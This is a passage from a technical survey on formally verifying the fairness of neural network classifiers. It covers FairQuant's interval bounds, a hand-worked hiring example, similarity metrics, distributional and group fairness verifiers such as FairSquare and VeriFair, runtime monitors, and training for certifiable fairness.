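FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues, computes bounds on the network's score instead of using a solver. For a given region of the input domain, it computes these bounds twice, once with the protected attribute fixed at its first value and once at its second. Each pass produces an interval that contains every score the network can give to that group in that region. FairQuant then compares the two intervals with the decision threshold, which here is zero.

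| Position of the two intervals | Verdict for the region |
|---|---|
| both entirely above 0, or both entirely below 0 | fair: nobody's label changes |
| one entirely above 0 and the other entirely below 0 | unfair: everybody's label changes |
| any other position | undecided |

The "unfair" verdict is stronger than a counterexample because it covers every pair in the region. A protected attribute with three values needs three passes. In the experiments, the protected attribute always had two values, partly because Kim and colleagues reduced race in the COMPAS data to white and non-white. The COMPAS results therefore cannot show how a network would treat different non-white groups if its input recorded race in more detail.

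The passes use symbolic intervals, a form of linear relaxation. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the two bounds are parallel lines:

(u/(u − l))·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(z − l)

When a region is undecided, FairQuant cuts it in half and analyses each half. To choose which attribute to cut, it estimates how much each one can change the score. It does this by multiplying the attribute's gradient (how fast the score changes as the attribute changes), averaged over the two groups, by the width of the attribute's range in that region. A poor choice slows the analysis but cannot make a verdict wrong.

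Halving could go on for a very long time, so FairQuant has two stopping rules. From the fifteenth cut onwards, it also tests up to ten random people in each undecided region. If changing the protected attribute reverses the label for any of them, it records a counterexample, leaves the region undecided and stops cutting it. It stops cutting every other region after 20 cuts, when the region covers about a millionth of the domain.

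Finally, FairQuant adds up the shares of the fair regions to get the certified percentage, and the shares of the unfair regions to get the falsified percentage. Both are lower bounds on the true percentages, because an undecided region may contain people of either kind.

### A hiring network worked by hand

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that decides whom to hire. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, gender x₂ (0 for women, 1 for men) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It has two hidden neurons:

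h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂

An output above 0 means the applicant gets the job. There are five interview scores and six levels of experience, so there are 30 pairs, each made up of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical.

In the pass for women, x₂ = 0. The input of h₁ lies between 2 and 16, so h₁ is always active and needs no relaxation. The input of h₂ lies between −1 and 1.8, so h₂ is unstable. Here u/(u − l) = 1.8/2.8, or about 0.643, and the bounds on the output are

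lower: 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643

upper: 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃

The lower expression has its minimum, −0.2, at x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 5. The upper expression has its maximum, 2.64, at x₁ = 5 and x₃ = 0. The same steps for men give an interval from −0.8 to 2.37. Both intervals contain 0, so the domain is undecided.

FairQuant chooses which input to cut by multiplying a bound on each input's gradient by that input's range. The classifier's score rises by at most 0.6 for each point of the interview score x₁, which has a range of 4, so the estimate for x₁ is 2.4. For experience, the bound is 0.24 and the range is 5, so the estimate is 1.2. FairQuant therefore cuts the interview score, which has the larger estimate, and later cuts it again.

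| Interview scores | Pairs | Bounds for women | Bounds for men | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30 | −0.2 to 2.64 | −0.8 to 2.37 | undecided |
| 4 and 5 | 12 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.0 to 2.36 | fair |
| 1 to 3 | 18 | −0.2 to 1.65 | −0.8 to 1.2 | undecided |
| 3 | 6 | 1.0 to 1.62 | 0.4 to 1.2 | fair |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | −0.2 to 1.13 | −0.8 to 0.6 | undecided |

The first cut certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The second adds six more, which makes 60%. The last 12 pairs are few enough to calculate directly:

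| Applicant | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, score 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Man, score 1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
| Woman, score 2 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Man, score 2 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The network treats the man and the woman differently in six pairs. With an interview score of 1, it hires the woman and rejects the man if both have three years' experience or less. With a score of 2, it does so if both have four or five years. It treats the man and the woman the same in the other six pairs in the table, so the final count is 24 fair pairs and six unfair ones.

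FairQuant's tests cannot reach this result, however finely it divides the inputs. The man with a score of 1 and no experience has an output of exactly 0. The network rejects him because only an output above 0 leads to a job, but the tests require one output interval to lie strictly below 0. The pair that includes him therefore stays undecided, and the best possible result is 80% fair, 16.7% unfair and 3.3% undecided. Fairify's query also uses strict inequalities, so Z3 would not count this pair as a counterexample, and if it were the only unfair pair, Z3 would report that the network is fair. Defining a rejection as an output of at most 0 fixes this problem in both tools.

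### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on the 25 networks from Biswas and Rajan and seven that they trained themselves on the COMPAS data, with between 24 and 10,000 hidden neurons. Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory. FairQuant finished analyzing every network, the slowest in about eight minutes, and found counterexamples in all 32, while Fairify found them in 20. The table gives some of the results, with GC for German credit, BM for bank marketing and AC for Adult census.

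| Network | Protected attribute | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-3 | age | 9 | 2.98% | 58.44% | 7 seconds |
| GC-4 | age | 10 | 99.00% | 99.65% | under 1 second |
| BM-5 | age | 32 | 77.25% | 96.27% | 1 second |
| AC-1 | gender | 24 | 0.03% | 90.68% | 3 seconds |
| AC-5 | gender | 128 | 0% | 19.12% | 4 minutes |
| compas-7 | race | 10,000 | 0% (out of memory) | 97.59% | 101 seconds |

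FairQuant is clearly faster, but the certified percentages also depend on how finely each tool divides the input space. On GC-3, Fairify had settled 200 of its 201 regions after eight minutes, proving six fair and finding a counterexample in each of the other 194. A single counterexample makes the whole region count as uncertified. Fairify's percentage on this network is low because its regions are large and it does not divide them further. A version that did would certify more. On the Adult networks, the solver was the bottleneck. In Biswas and Rajan's run on AC-5, with race as the protected attribute, Fairify got through 10 of 16,000 regions in half an hour.

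A network with a low certified percentage from FairQuant may still be mostly fair. On AC-5, FairQuant certified 19.12% of the domain and left 80.87% undecided. It found 71,012 counterexamples, each in a different small region, and stopped dividing a region once it found one there. Most people in those regions may still receive equal treatment. The falsified percentage is 0 for all 25 of the older networks, so the results set no upper limit below 100% on the share of the domain that is fair.

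FairQuant's result for compas-7 stands out because the network has 10,000 neurons, far more than Fairify can handle, but the COMPAS networks have only six inputs and a small domain. On the smallest of them, Fairify found two counterexamples, which Kim and colleagues count as 0.32% of the domain, so the whole domain contains 625 pairs. FairQuant's figures for all seven networks fit this total. On compas-7, for example, it falsified 2.40% of the domain, which is 15 of the 625 pairs. Running the network on all 625 pairs would have given the same answer. The experiment shows that the two passes remain practical on a large network. Whether FairQuant can certify a large network over a large domain remains untested, because none of the networks with 13 or more inputs has more than 300 hidden neurons.

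A network can also score a high certified percentage by giving nearly everyone the same decision. FairQuant certified 99.65% of the domain for GC-4 and 99.80% for GC-5, whose accuracies are 70.67% and 69.33%. In the German data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and perfectly fair by this definition. GC-4 and GC-5 may be approving almost everyone.

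### Shares of the input domain and shares of people

The percentages from DeepGemini and FairQuant are shares of the input domain. They give equal weight to every combination of attribute values, although real applicants are not spread uniformly over those combinations. The German dataset has 1,000 records in a domain of over 435 trillion inputs. Many of those inputs describe very unusual people, and some describe people who could not exist. For example, Biswas and Rajan print a counterexample for a network trained on the Adult dataset in which both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

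In the hiring network, 80% of the pairs in the domain are fair, but the share of actual applicants treated fairly depends on who applies. If 60% of applicants have an interview score of 1 and at most three years' experience, and all the others score 3 or more, the network treats only 40% of applicants fairly. If nobody scores below 3, it treats all of them fairly.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a fairness score above 95% before using a network for credit approval. This rule would not guarantee fair treatment for 95% of the bank's customers, and it might reject a network whose unfair decisions all concern people who never apply. Kim and colleagues point out that FairQuant can use a non-uniform distribution instead. It would then weight each region by the share of the population expected to fall in it, which requires a good estimate of how often each combination of attributes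 occurs. Whatever distribution is used, if a new applicant falls in a region that FairQuant has certified, changing the protected attribute will not change that applicant's label.

The alternative is to start from real records. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, drew 100 records at random from each dataset and computed the exact set of outputs that the network can produce for inputs around each one. Their Verified Fairness score is the share of these records for which the property holds. When only the protected attribute could change, the score was between 74% and 89% for nine networks. This check doesn't need a verifier, because running the network twice per record would give the same result. A verifier becomes necessary when the other attributes may also vary slightly.

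The two kinds of percentage can differ widely. For an Adult network with 50 hidden neurons and gender as the protected attribute, FairQuant certified 33.29% of the domain, while FairNNV verified 87% of the sampled records. With 200 neurons, the figures were 24.79% and 88%. The comparison is rough because the networks in each pair have the same number of neurons but were trained separately, and FairQuant's figures are lower bounds. Still, it suggests that much of the domain FairQuant could not certify contains few real people. Each FairNNV figure is based on 100 records, so chance alone can move it by several points, and it gives no guarantee to anyone outside the sample and the small regions around it.

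Tumlin and colleagues also used FairNNV to check three Adult networks that they had retrained to reduce bias, so that a second model could no longer easily infer a person's gender from the predictions. Three standard measures of group fairness improved on all three networks, but the Verified Fairness scores generally fell when small changes were allowed in the ordinary attributes. The cause is uncertain. One explanation they offer is that the retraining corrected the networks' behaviour only where there were training data, while the verifier also covers the space between the records.

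FairNNV is now part of NNV, a general verification tool from Vanderbilt University. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports new results for two Adult networks. The tool verified 89% and 87% of records when only the protected attribute changed. When the numerical ordinary attributes could also vary by up to 0.10, it verified only 22% and 27%. The average time per record for the 50-neuron network rose from 0.72 to 98.7 seconds. Some of the drop in verified records is unavoidable, because a wider tolerance brings more records within reach of the decision boundary.

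### Verifiers since FairQuant

FairQuant remains the main reference point for checking neural networks over their whole input domain. In 2026, Ma and colleagues still described it as the latest step in the line from DeepGemini through Fairify. Most newer work either measures something different or uses a different type of model.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, which measures how severe a violation is. HyFair encodes the network as a mixed-integer programme and searches for a pair of people whose scores differ by more than a set tolerance. From each such pair, it starts a random search over all combinations of protected values and counts how many clearly different scores the same person could receive. On AC-2, with 90 combinations, the highest count was 19. A network that can give one person 19 clearly different scores is far more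 arbitrary than one that can give only two, but a test of pairs would count both simply as unfair. HyFair found an average of 18.6 violating pairs on this network, compared with 0.6 for Fairify. Akash and colleagues used Fairify as their baseline, so the result does not show whether HyFair improves on FairQuant.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the approach of DeepGemini and FairQuant to work with any type of model, but found that the adapted version gives only lower bounds and becomes slow as models grow. Their own method gives a lower and an upper bound at any moment, so a user can stop it and still know how much remains undecided. But it relies on decision tree ensembles dividing the inputs into finitely many boxes with a constant score in each, which neural networks do not do. *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (2025) instead replaces the network's multiplications with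 Boolean logic gates, so that a solver for logical formulas can check fairness for all pairs of inputs. On five datasets, these networks were easy to verify and still predicted well. This helps an organisation that is about to train a new model, but not one that needs to check an existing network.

FairQuant bounds the scores of women and men in separate passes, so it loses the information that each woman is compared with an otherwise identical man. The work most likely to improve on it directly is *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies verifiers that keep this information by bounding the difference between two copies of the network at every neuron. If the inputs of a ReLU differ by d between the copies, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. When the sign of d is unknown, the bounds are loose, and the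 paper's tool, SABRE, splits the problem into the cases d < 0 and d > 0. Earlier tools split on whether a neuron in one of the copies is active.

In the hiring network, bounding the score difference within each pair directly gives a much tighter range than subtracting separate intervals. Between a woman and the man paired with her, the input of h₁ always differs by 0.5 and the input of h₂ by 0.7. Since h₁ is always active, its output also differs by 0.5, while the output of h₂ differs by between 0 and 0.7. The man's final score minus the woman's therefore lies between 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and 0.1, which is exactly the true range. Subtracting FairQuant's two intervals for the whole domain gives −3.44 to 2.57. With the tighter bound, two people in a pair can receive different labels only if the woman's score lies between −0.1 and 0.6, so every region where women score above 0.6 can be certified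 fair without a second pass.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image classification. Each problem was to check whether similar inputs produce similar scores, and SABRE solved more of them in less time than methods that split individual neurons. Nobody appears to have tried it on the fairness networks. The undecided pairs there have scores close to the threshold, and a bound on the difference between two scores is not enough to show whether both individuals get the same label.

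## Certifying fairness under a similarity metric or across a population

Fairify and FairQuant compare people who differ only in protected attributes, so each person has only a few counterparts. When similarity is defined by a distance metric, each person may have infinitely many counterparts, who can differ slightly in every attribute at once. The verifier then has to bound how much the score can change among all of them. But a metric can also count two people as similar when they differ in a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode.

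### Similarity metrics and how to learn them

Benussi and colleagues certify networks under two main kinds of metric. The weighted metric is

d(x, x′) = (Σ θᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Protected attributes get a weight θᵢ of zero, so they never add to the distance. If the weights multiply the differences themselves, the distance approaches the largest value of θᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| as p grows. Requiring d ≤ ε then gives each attribute its own tolerance, ε/θᵢ. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) describes setting θᵢ to 1 divided by the strength of the attribute's correlation with the protected one, which gives likely proxies a larger tolerance. With ε = 0.2, two similar people could differ by 0.1 in an attribute with a correlation of 0.5, but only by 0.02 in one with a correlation of 0.1.

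The Mahalanobis metric also takes account of combinations of attributes:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′))

The matrix S determines how much a difference in each direction counts toward the distance. To compute S, an analyst can train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the ordinary ones. The model's weights give a direction a that is predictive of the protected attribute. If a has length 1, setting S = I − aaᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, excludes differences along a from the distance.

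Suppose there are two ordinary attributes, income and a postcode score, and a = (0.6, 0.8). Two people who differ by 0.3 in income and 0.4 in postcode score differ exactly along a, so their distance under the similarity metric is 0. If they differ by 0.4 and −0.3 instead, that distance is 0.5. The straight-line distance is 0.5 in both cases.

The metric can also come from human judgements. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods. FACE starts from groups of people or texts that ought to receive the same treatment, finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most, and removes those directions from the distance. EXPLORE starts from pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not. It assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^D), where D is the squared distance,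 so the probability falls from 100% at D = 0 to about 54% at D = 1. It then picks the matrix defining the distance that makes the recorded labels most likely.

FACE makes better use of large, consistent groups. But if the members of a group also differ in ways that matter for the decision, FACE partly removes those differences, and the error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues prove has a term that does not shrink with more data. EXPLORE handles inconsistent judgements better. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead learns a metric from ratings of single individuals, because records of such ratings may already exist. None of the verifiers below can detect a badly chosen metric.

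### Bounding the score over the whole domain

For a network f that outputs a probability, Benussi and colleagues ask how far apart the outputs for two similar people can be:

δ_max = the maximum of |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε

If δ_max is at most δ, the network satisfies ε-δ fairness. The question becomes a mixed-integer programme containing two copies of the network, with both people as variables. The programme accepts only linear constraints, so it needs linear substitutes for the network's curved activation functions and for the metric.

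For each neuron, the method divides the range of possible inputs into segments on which the activation function curves only one way. On each segment, a straight line between the endpoints bounds the function from one side, and the tangent at the midpoint bounds it from the other. Integer variables select the segment that applies. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z between 0 and 2, the line between the endpoints is up to 0.04 below the curve. Halving the segment reduces this maximum gap to about 0.01. With 32 grid points on the range from −5 to 5, the error is around 0.00001.

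This encoding represents ReLUs exactly, but even a ReLU network needs the approximation for its final sigmoid. A robustness verifier can usually skip the sigmoid because it does not change which label is predicted, but a verifier that bounds probabilities has to include it.

The largest-difference version of the weighted metric is already linear. For the Mahalanobis metric, Benussi and colleagues rotate the attributes to line up with the main directions of S and limit the difference along each one. In the income and postcode example, this gives

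|0.8 × (difference in income) − 0.6 × (difference in postcode score)| ≤ ε

and no limit along a. With more attributes, the limits describe a rotated box that contains the true set of similar pairs and some others besides. The extra pairs can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid. The solver lowers its upper bound as it runs, so a user can stop it at any time and keep the current bound as a certificate.

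The main experiments used networks with one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25, and three minutes per problem. The datasets covered income, credit risk, payment defaults and violent crime rates. None of the networks received the protected attributes, yet for every network the bound exceeded 0.5 by ε = 0.25. Because this is an upper bound, it shows only that the method could not rule out two similar people whose probabilities differ by more than 0.5, which would put them on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold. Benussi and colleagues take the result to mean that two similar people would get different labels, but proving that requires finding an actual pair.

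The bounds tended to fall as the networks got deeper, the opposite of the usual pattern for adversarial robustness. In another test on the crime data, Benussi and colleagues obtained non-trivial bounds for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each. These bounds rose with network size, probably in part because the solver made less progress on larger problems within the time limit.

### CertiFair and what its percentages mean

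*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) checks whether a network can give different labels to two similar people, where "similar" means that each attribute differs by no more than its own tolerance. The method joins two copies of the network and adds an output that equals 0 when the two labels agree and 1 when they differ. An existing verifier, PeregriNN, then searches for an input that makes this output positive. The method refines the triangular relaxation as needed, and is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

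To measure how widespread unfairness is, Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into one partition for each combination of categorical values, and report the share of partitions without a counterexample. These are the results for networks with ordinary training, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons (30 for the German data):

| Dataset | Only the protected attribute differs | Numerical attributes may also differ slightly |
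|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% | 6.40% |
| German credit | 14.81% | 8.64% |
| COMPAS | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Law School | 34.16% | 6.87% |

Allowing numerical differences only adds pairs to check, so it should never raise the certified percentage. It did on Adult, which suggests that the two runs also differed in some way that the paper does not report. The same problem affects a test on Adult with several tolerances, where the certified percentage rises from 6.56% at a tolerance of 0.02 to 65.98% at 0.03. Comparisons at a single tolerance are safer. At 0.03, the verifier found no counterexample around any of the training records, but it found at least one in about a third of the partitions. Proofs around training records are therefore weak evidence of fairness in the rest of the domain.

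The decision-boundary problem also affects the right-hand column. If the numerical attributes vary continuously, a partition can pass only if the network gives everyone in it the same label, whatever their age or working hours. The output of a network certified on 100% of such partitions would therefore depend only on the categorical attributes.

### Average fairness across likely populations

Global certificates cover every possible person, including implausible ones such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small-business loan. Checking only the training data would be too narrow, because a classifier that is individually fair on its training set may not be fair across the population. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) makes this point and proposes a weaker requirement that does carry over to the population: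 for all but a small share of random pairs of people, if the two are similar, the classifier treats them similarly. That share has to be very small, because if only one random pair in 1,000 is similar, a classifier could fail on every similar pair and still satisfy the requirement for 99.9% of pairs.

Wicker and colleagues instead look at each person's worst case and average it over a population. Let I(x) be the largest change in the network's output between person x and anyone within distance ε of x. A network has distributional individual fairness if

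the average of I(x) over P is at most δ, for every population P within distance γ of the data

The distance between populations is the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one population into the other.

Wicker and colleagues bound I(x) quickly by enclosing everyone similar to x in a box. If C is the inverse of the matrix S in the Mahalanobis metric, anyone within ε of x differs from x by at most ε√Cᵢᵢ in attribute i. Interval bound propagation then gives a range that contains the network's outputs over the box, and the width of that range is an upper bound on I(x). This convex approximation replaces a mixed-integer search with about two runs of the network, but the bound is looser because the box also contains many people who are not similar to x. Similar people occupy a smaller share of the box as the number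 of attributes grows, just as a circle fills 79% of the square around it but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box.

The box requires S to be invertible, and the projection matrix I − aaᵀ is not. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless describe building their metric with such a projection. If the projection matrix replaced C, the box in the income and postcode example would allow differences of only 0.04 and 0.03 at ε = 0.05. It would exclude the two people who differ by 0.3 and 0.4, even though the distance between them under the metric is 0. A valid box would have to let both attributes vary over their whole range. Anyone relying on such a certificate should check which matrix the code uses.

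The next step allows for shifts in the population. If person i in the sample moves by a distance φᵢ, the method keeps the region centred on the original person and widens its radius from ε to ε + φᵢ. If both distances use the same scale, the wider region contains the moved person and everyone similar to them. An optimiser then searches for the distances φᵢ that maximise the average bound while keeping the average distance within γ. With 1,000 people and γ = 0.1, the distances can total up to 100. The worst case might spread this total evenly or move 50 people by 2 each.

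This calculation covers shifted populations with one equally weighted person for each person in the sample. Wicker and colleagues also offer a proof for every population within γ, but it uses an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance where a lower bound is needed. For example, in a sample of one person, moving 1% of that person's weight by 10 gives a population at distance 0.1, but the calculation with γ = 0.1 only considers moving the whole person by at most 0.1. With 1,000 people, leaving out populations that split a person's weight makes little difference, because the worst case needs to split at most one person, who contributes at most 0.001 to the average.

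The guarantee applies to an average, not to any particular person. An average of 0.05 over 1,000 people is possible even if the output could change from 0 to 1 for 50 of them.

The sample also introduces error. By Wicker and colleagues' lemma, the estimate lies within τ of the true value with probability 1 − λ if the sample has at least ln(2/λ)/(2τ²) people. With the 1,000 people in their experiments, τ is about 0.043 at 95% confidence. The bound is sound only if the optimiser reaches the true maximum. In a test against a slower numerical search, the optimiser stopped below the reference value in six of 15 cases, by up to 0.033.

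These errors matter when the certified value is small. The main experiments used US census data and networks with two layers of 256 neurons. When training did no more than leave out the protected attribute, the bounds were 0.999 or 1.000, which guarantee almost nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1. Networks trained to keep the bound low had bounds between 0.042 and 0.071 but were less accurate.

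Wicker and colleagues also trained networks on data from California and applied them to other states. They set γ from the measured distances between states, which reached about 0.15 for predicting employment and 0.4 for predicting health insurance. The upper bounds stayed above the unfairness observed in the other states and were reasonably tight for the networks trained with the bound. In practice, someone has to choose γ before seeing the new population.

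### Group fairness needs a model of the population

Group fairness compares rates, such as the share of men and the share of women a lender approves. A single pair of people cannot show a violation, and verifying it requires knowing how common each kind of applicant is.

Neither kind of fairness implies the other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have at least five years' experience.

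| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Whose decision changes with their sex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone with at least five years | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | nobody's |
| Approve men with at least five years and women with less | 60% | 60% | 1 | everybody's |

A verifier of individual fairness would certify the experience rule, even though that rule fails the "80% rule", a US guideline under which the lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The other rule has equal approval rates but is as unfair to individuals as a rule can be.

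Trained networks can also do well on individual fairness but poorly on group fairness, or the reverse. Benussi and colleagues trained for individual fairness on the Adult data and certified an average bound of 0.006 on the change in output between similar people. But the gap in equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, was 0.600. On the payment-default data, networks without fairness training had a gap of only 0.014 but an individual bound of 0.230.

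*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) is a verifier for group fairness. It takes as input the decision program and a population model, which is a second program that generates random applicants. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) explains the method. The applicants who belong to a given group and get the job form a region in the space of attributes. The probability of that region is its volume, weighted by how common each point is. FairSquare fills the region with boxes that do not overlap and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound that rises with each box. Doing the same for rejected applicants gives an upper bound on the hiring rate. The program can be judged fair or unfair once the bounds show which side of the threshold the ratio of the two groups' rates is on. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) estimates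 the ratio itself, which is more informative than a yes or no, but its sampling tool does not directly guarantee the estimate's accuracy.

FairSquare's answers are certain, but the largest network in its benchmark has 37 parameters. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) accepts a tiny chance of error in order to handle much larger networks. Its tool, VeriFair, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates each group's rate. VeriFair's error bounds remain valid however long sampling continues, so it can stop as soon as the estimates are precise enough to decide whether the classifier is fair.

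In one of their examples, a program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. In the population model, college rank has a mean of 25 and a spread of 10 for everyone. Years of experience have a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women, with a spread of 5 for both. If the spreads are standard deviations, the program makes offers to 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.864, which passes the 80% rule but would fail a 90% rule.

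VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on 30 of FairSquare's 39 benchmark problems and finished all 39 within 200 seconds, with the chance of a wrong answer set to one in ten billion. FairSquare ran out of time on four. VeriFair also handled a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. Bastani and colleagues tested whether the network recognised dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as those drawn inside it. After about ten minutes and 28,000 samples, VeriFair reported that the network did not.

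VeriFair's running time depends heavily on how close the true ratio is to the threshold, and it may never stop if the two are exactly equal. The ratio for the sketch network was about 0.59. VeriFair needed 84 hours with the threshold at 0.60, and had not reached an answer after 96 hours with the threshold at 0.59.

The one-in-ten-billion figure accounts only for sampling error, so the answer can still be wrong if the population model is inaccurate. In the hiring example, if women applicants average eight years' experience instead of ten, 73.2% of them receive an offer, the ratio drops to 0.749, and the program fails the 80% rule.

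One way to make a group certificate hold under such shifts is to split the population into subpopulations and let their shares vary. The program makes an offer to everyone with more than five years' experience and to the 2.3% of the others who come from top-five colleges. If s is the share of women with more than five years' experience, the women's offer rate is s + 0.023(1 − s). The men's rate cannot exceed 100%, so the program passes the 80% rule whenever s is at least 79.6%, however the men's experience changes. In the original population model, s is 84.1%. This certificate covers a family of populations, but it assumes that the makeup of each subpopulation stays fixed. If fewer of the less experienced women came from top-five colleges, the 2.3% would no longer hold.

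### Monitoring decisions as they are made

Gupta and colleagues built monitors that compare each new decision with earlier ones on similar inputs, without needing a population model. The monitors return any earlier cases that conflict with the new one, so that a person can review them together. The search is exact, so it finds every conflicting pair among the decisions made so far.

An alarm proves that the classifier violates the requirement of fairness over its whole domain, since the two cases are a counterexample. If there has been no alarm, the classifier may still be unfair, because two similar people whom it would treat unequally may not both have applied yet. Similar pairs may be rare when there are many attributes. Widening the tolerance produces more matches, but also more alarms about people just on either side of the decision boundary.

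The search takes longer as the record grows. Comparing the new case with every old one is simple and was fastest on the standard fairness datasets, which have at most about 49,000 records. For longer histories, Gupta and colleagues keep older cases in an index and rebuild it from time to time. They tested the monitors on a sequence of 10.5 million synthetic decisions with 12 or 24 attributes. These monitors must store every past case, whereas a monitor for group fairness needs only running totals.

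Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can also run on real applicants as they arrive, without a population model. It would eventually detect unequal rates, but possibly only after the classifier had been in use for some time. Gupta and colleagues likewise present monitoring as a complement to checks before deployment. In their experiments, models trained for robustness or fairness generally produced fewer violations than ordinary ones, but many still produced some.

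## Training or repairing a classifier so that its fairness can be proved

When a fairness check finds counterexamples, the classifier's owner can train a new network or repair the old one by changing some of its weights. If the check finds none but leaves most inputs undecided, the network may already be fair, and a longer run or a tighter verifier may prove it. Retraining can also help in this case, because a verifier decides more inputs when the network's bounds are tight.

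The simplest fairness property, which concerns only the protected attribute, requires neither special training nor repair. The owner can give the network the same value of that attribute for everyone, or run it once for each value and average the scores. Either change makes the property hold for every input, though it may reduce accuracy and does not address proxies for the attribute. More complex methods are useful mainly when the property also allows similar people to differ in ordinary attributes, or when the protected attribute is not a separate input, as in a photograph.

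### Early methods

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three parties. A regulator writes a rule that defines which people count as similar. For example, two people might be similar if they match in every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α in each numerical one. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers called a representation. A data consumer then trains a classifier on the representations.

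To train the encoder, the producer repeatedly searches for similar people whose representations are more than δ apart in some coordinate, and adjusts the encoder to bring them closer. The consumer trains the classifier to keep its label when the coordinates shift by up to δ. This training guarantees nothing by itself, so the certificate for a person x takes two further steps:

1. The producer uses mixed-integer programming to find ε, the largest difference in any coordinate between x's representation and that of anyone similar.
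2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box of radius ε around x's representation.

Everyone similar to x then receives the same label as x. The consumer needs only the representation and ε, and never sees the similarity rule or the original record. The box also contains points that correspond to no similar person, so some people whom the model treats fairly cannot be certified.

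On the Adult census data, with a similarity rule that allowed both categorical and numerical differences, the method raised the share of certified test records from 47.5% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. On the German credit data, the certified share rose from 68.0% to 95.5%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, about what approving everyone would achieve. A certificate took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, so a lender could compute one for each new applicant. These encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the approach fails if the producer ignores the similarity rule.

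Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, extended the idea to photographs of faces. Their method, LASSI, relies on a generative model that converts an image into a code and can convert the code back into exactly the same image. Subtracting the average code of faces without pale skin from the average code of faces with it gives a direction a. If an image has code z, the images similar to it are those with codes

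z + t·a, for every t between −ε and ε

These codes form a straight line, along which the skin tone in the decoded image changes gradually.

The networks are too large for exact solvers, so LASSI uses random sampling in both steps of the certificate. The producer adds noise to the image's position on the line and takes the centre of a small ball containing at least half of the resulting representations. This gives an upper bound d₁ on the distance between the original image's representation and that of any similar image. The consumer then uses randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input and gives a distance d₂ within which the label cannot change. If d₁ is less than d₂, all the similar images receive the same label. Each step has a small, chosen probability of error, and the certificate's total probability of error is at most their sum.

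For a classifier that predicts whether someone is smiling, LASSI raised the share of 312 test images certified with respect to skin tone from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. These figures depend on how the direction is chosen. When Peychev and colleagues took the direction from a linear classifier that detects pale skin, and adjusted the range of t, the ordinary network already had a certified share of 34.0%. They acknowledge that the line may leave out images that a person would consider similar, and the certificate does not cover those.

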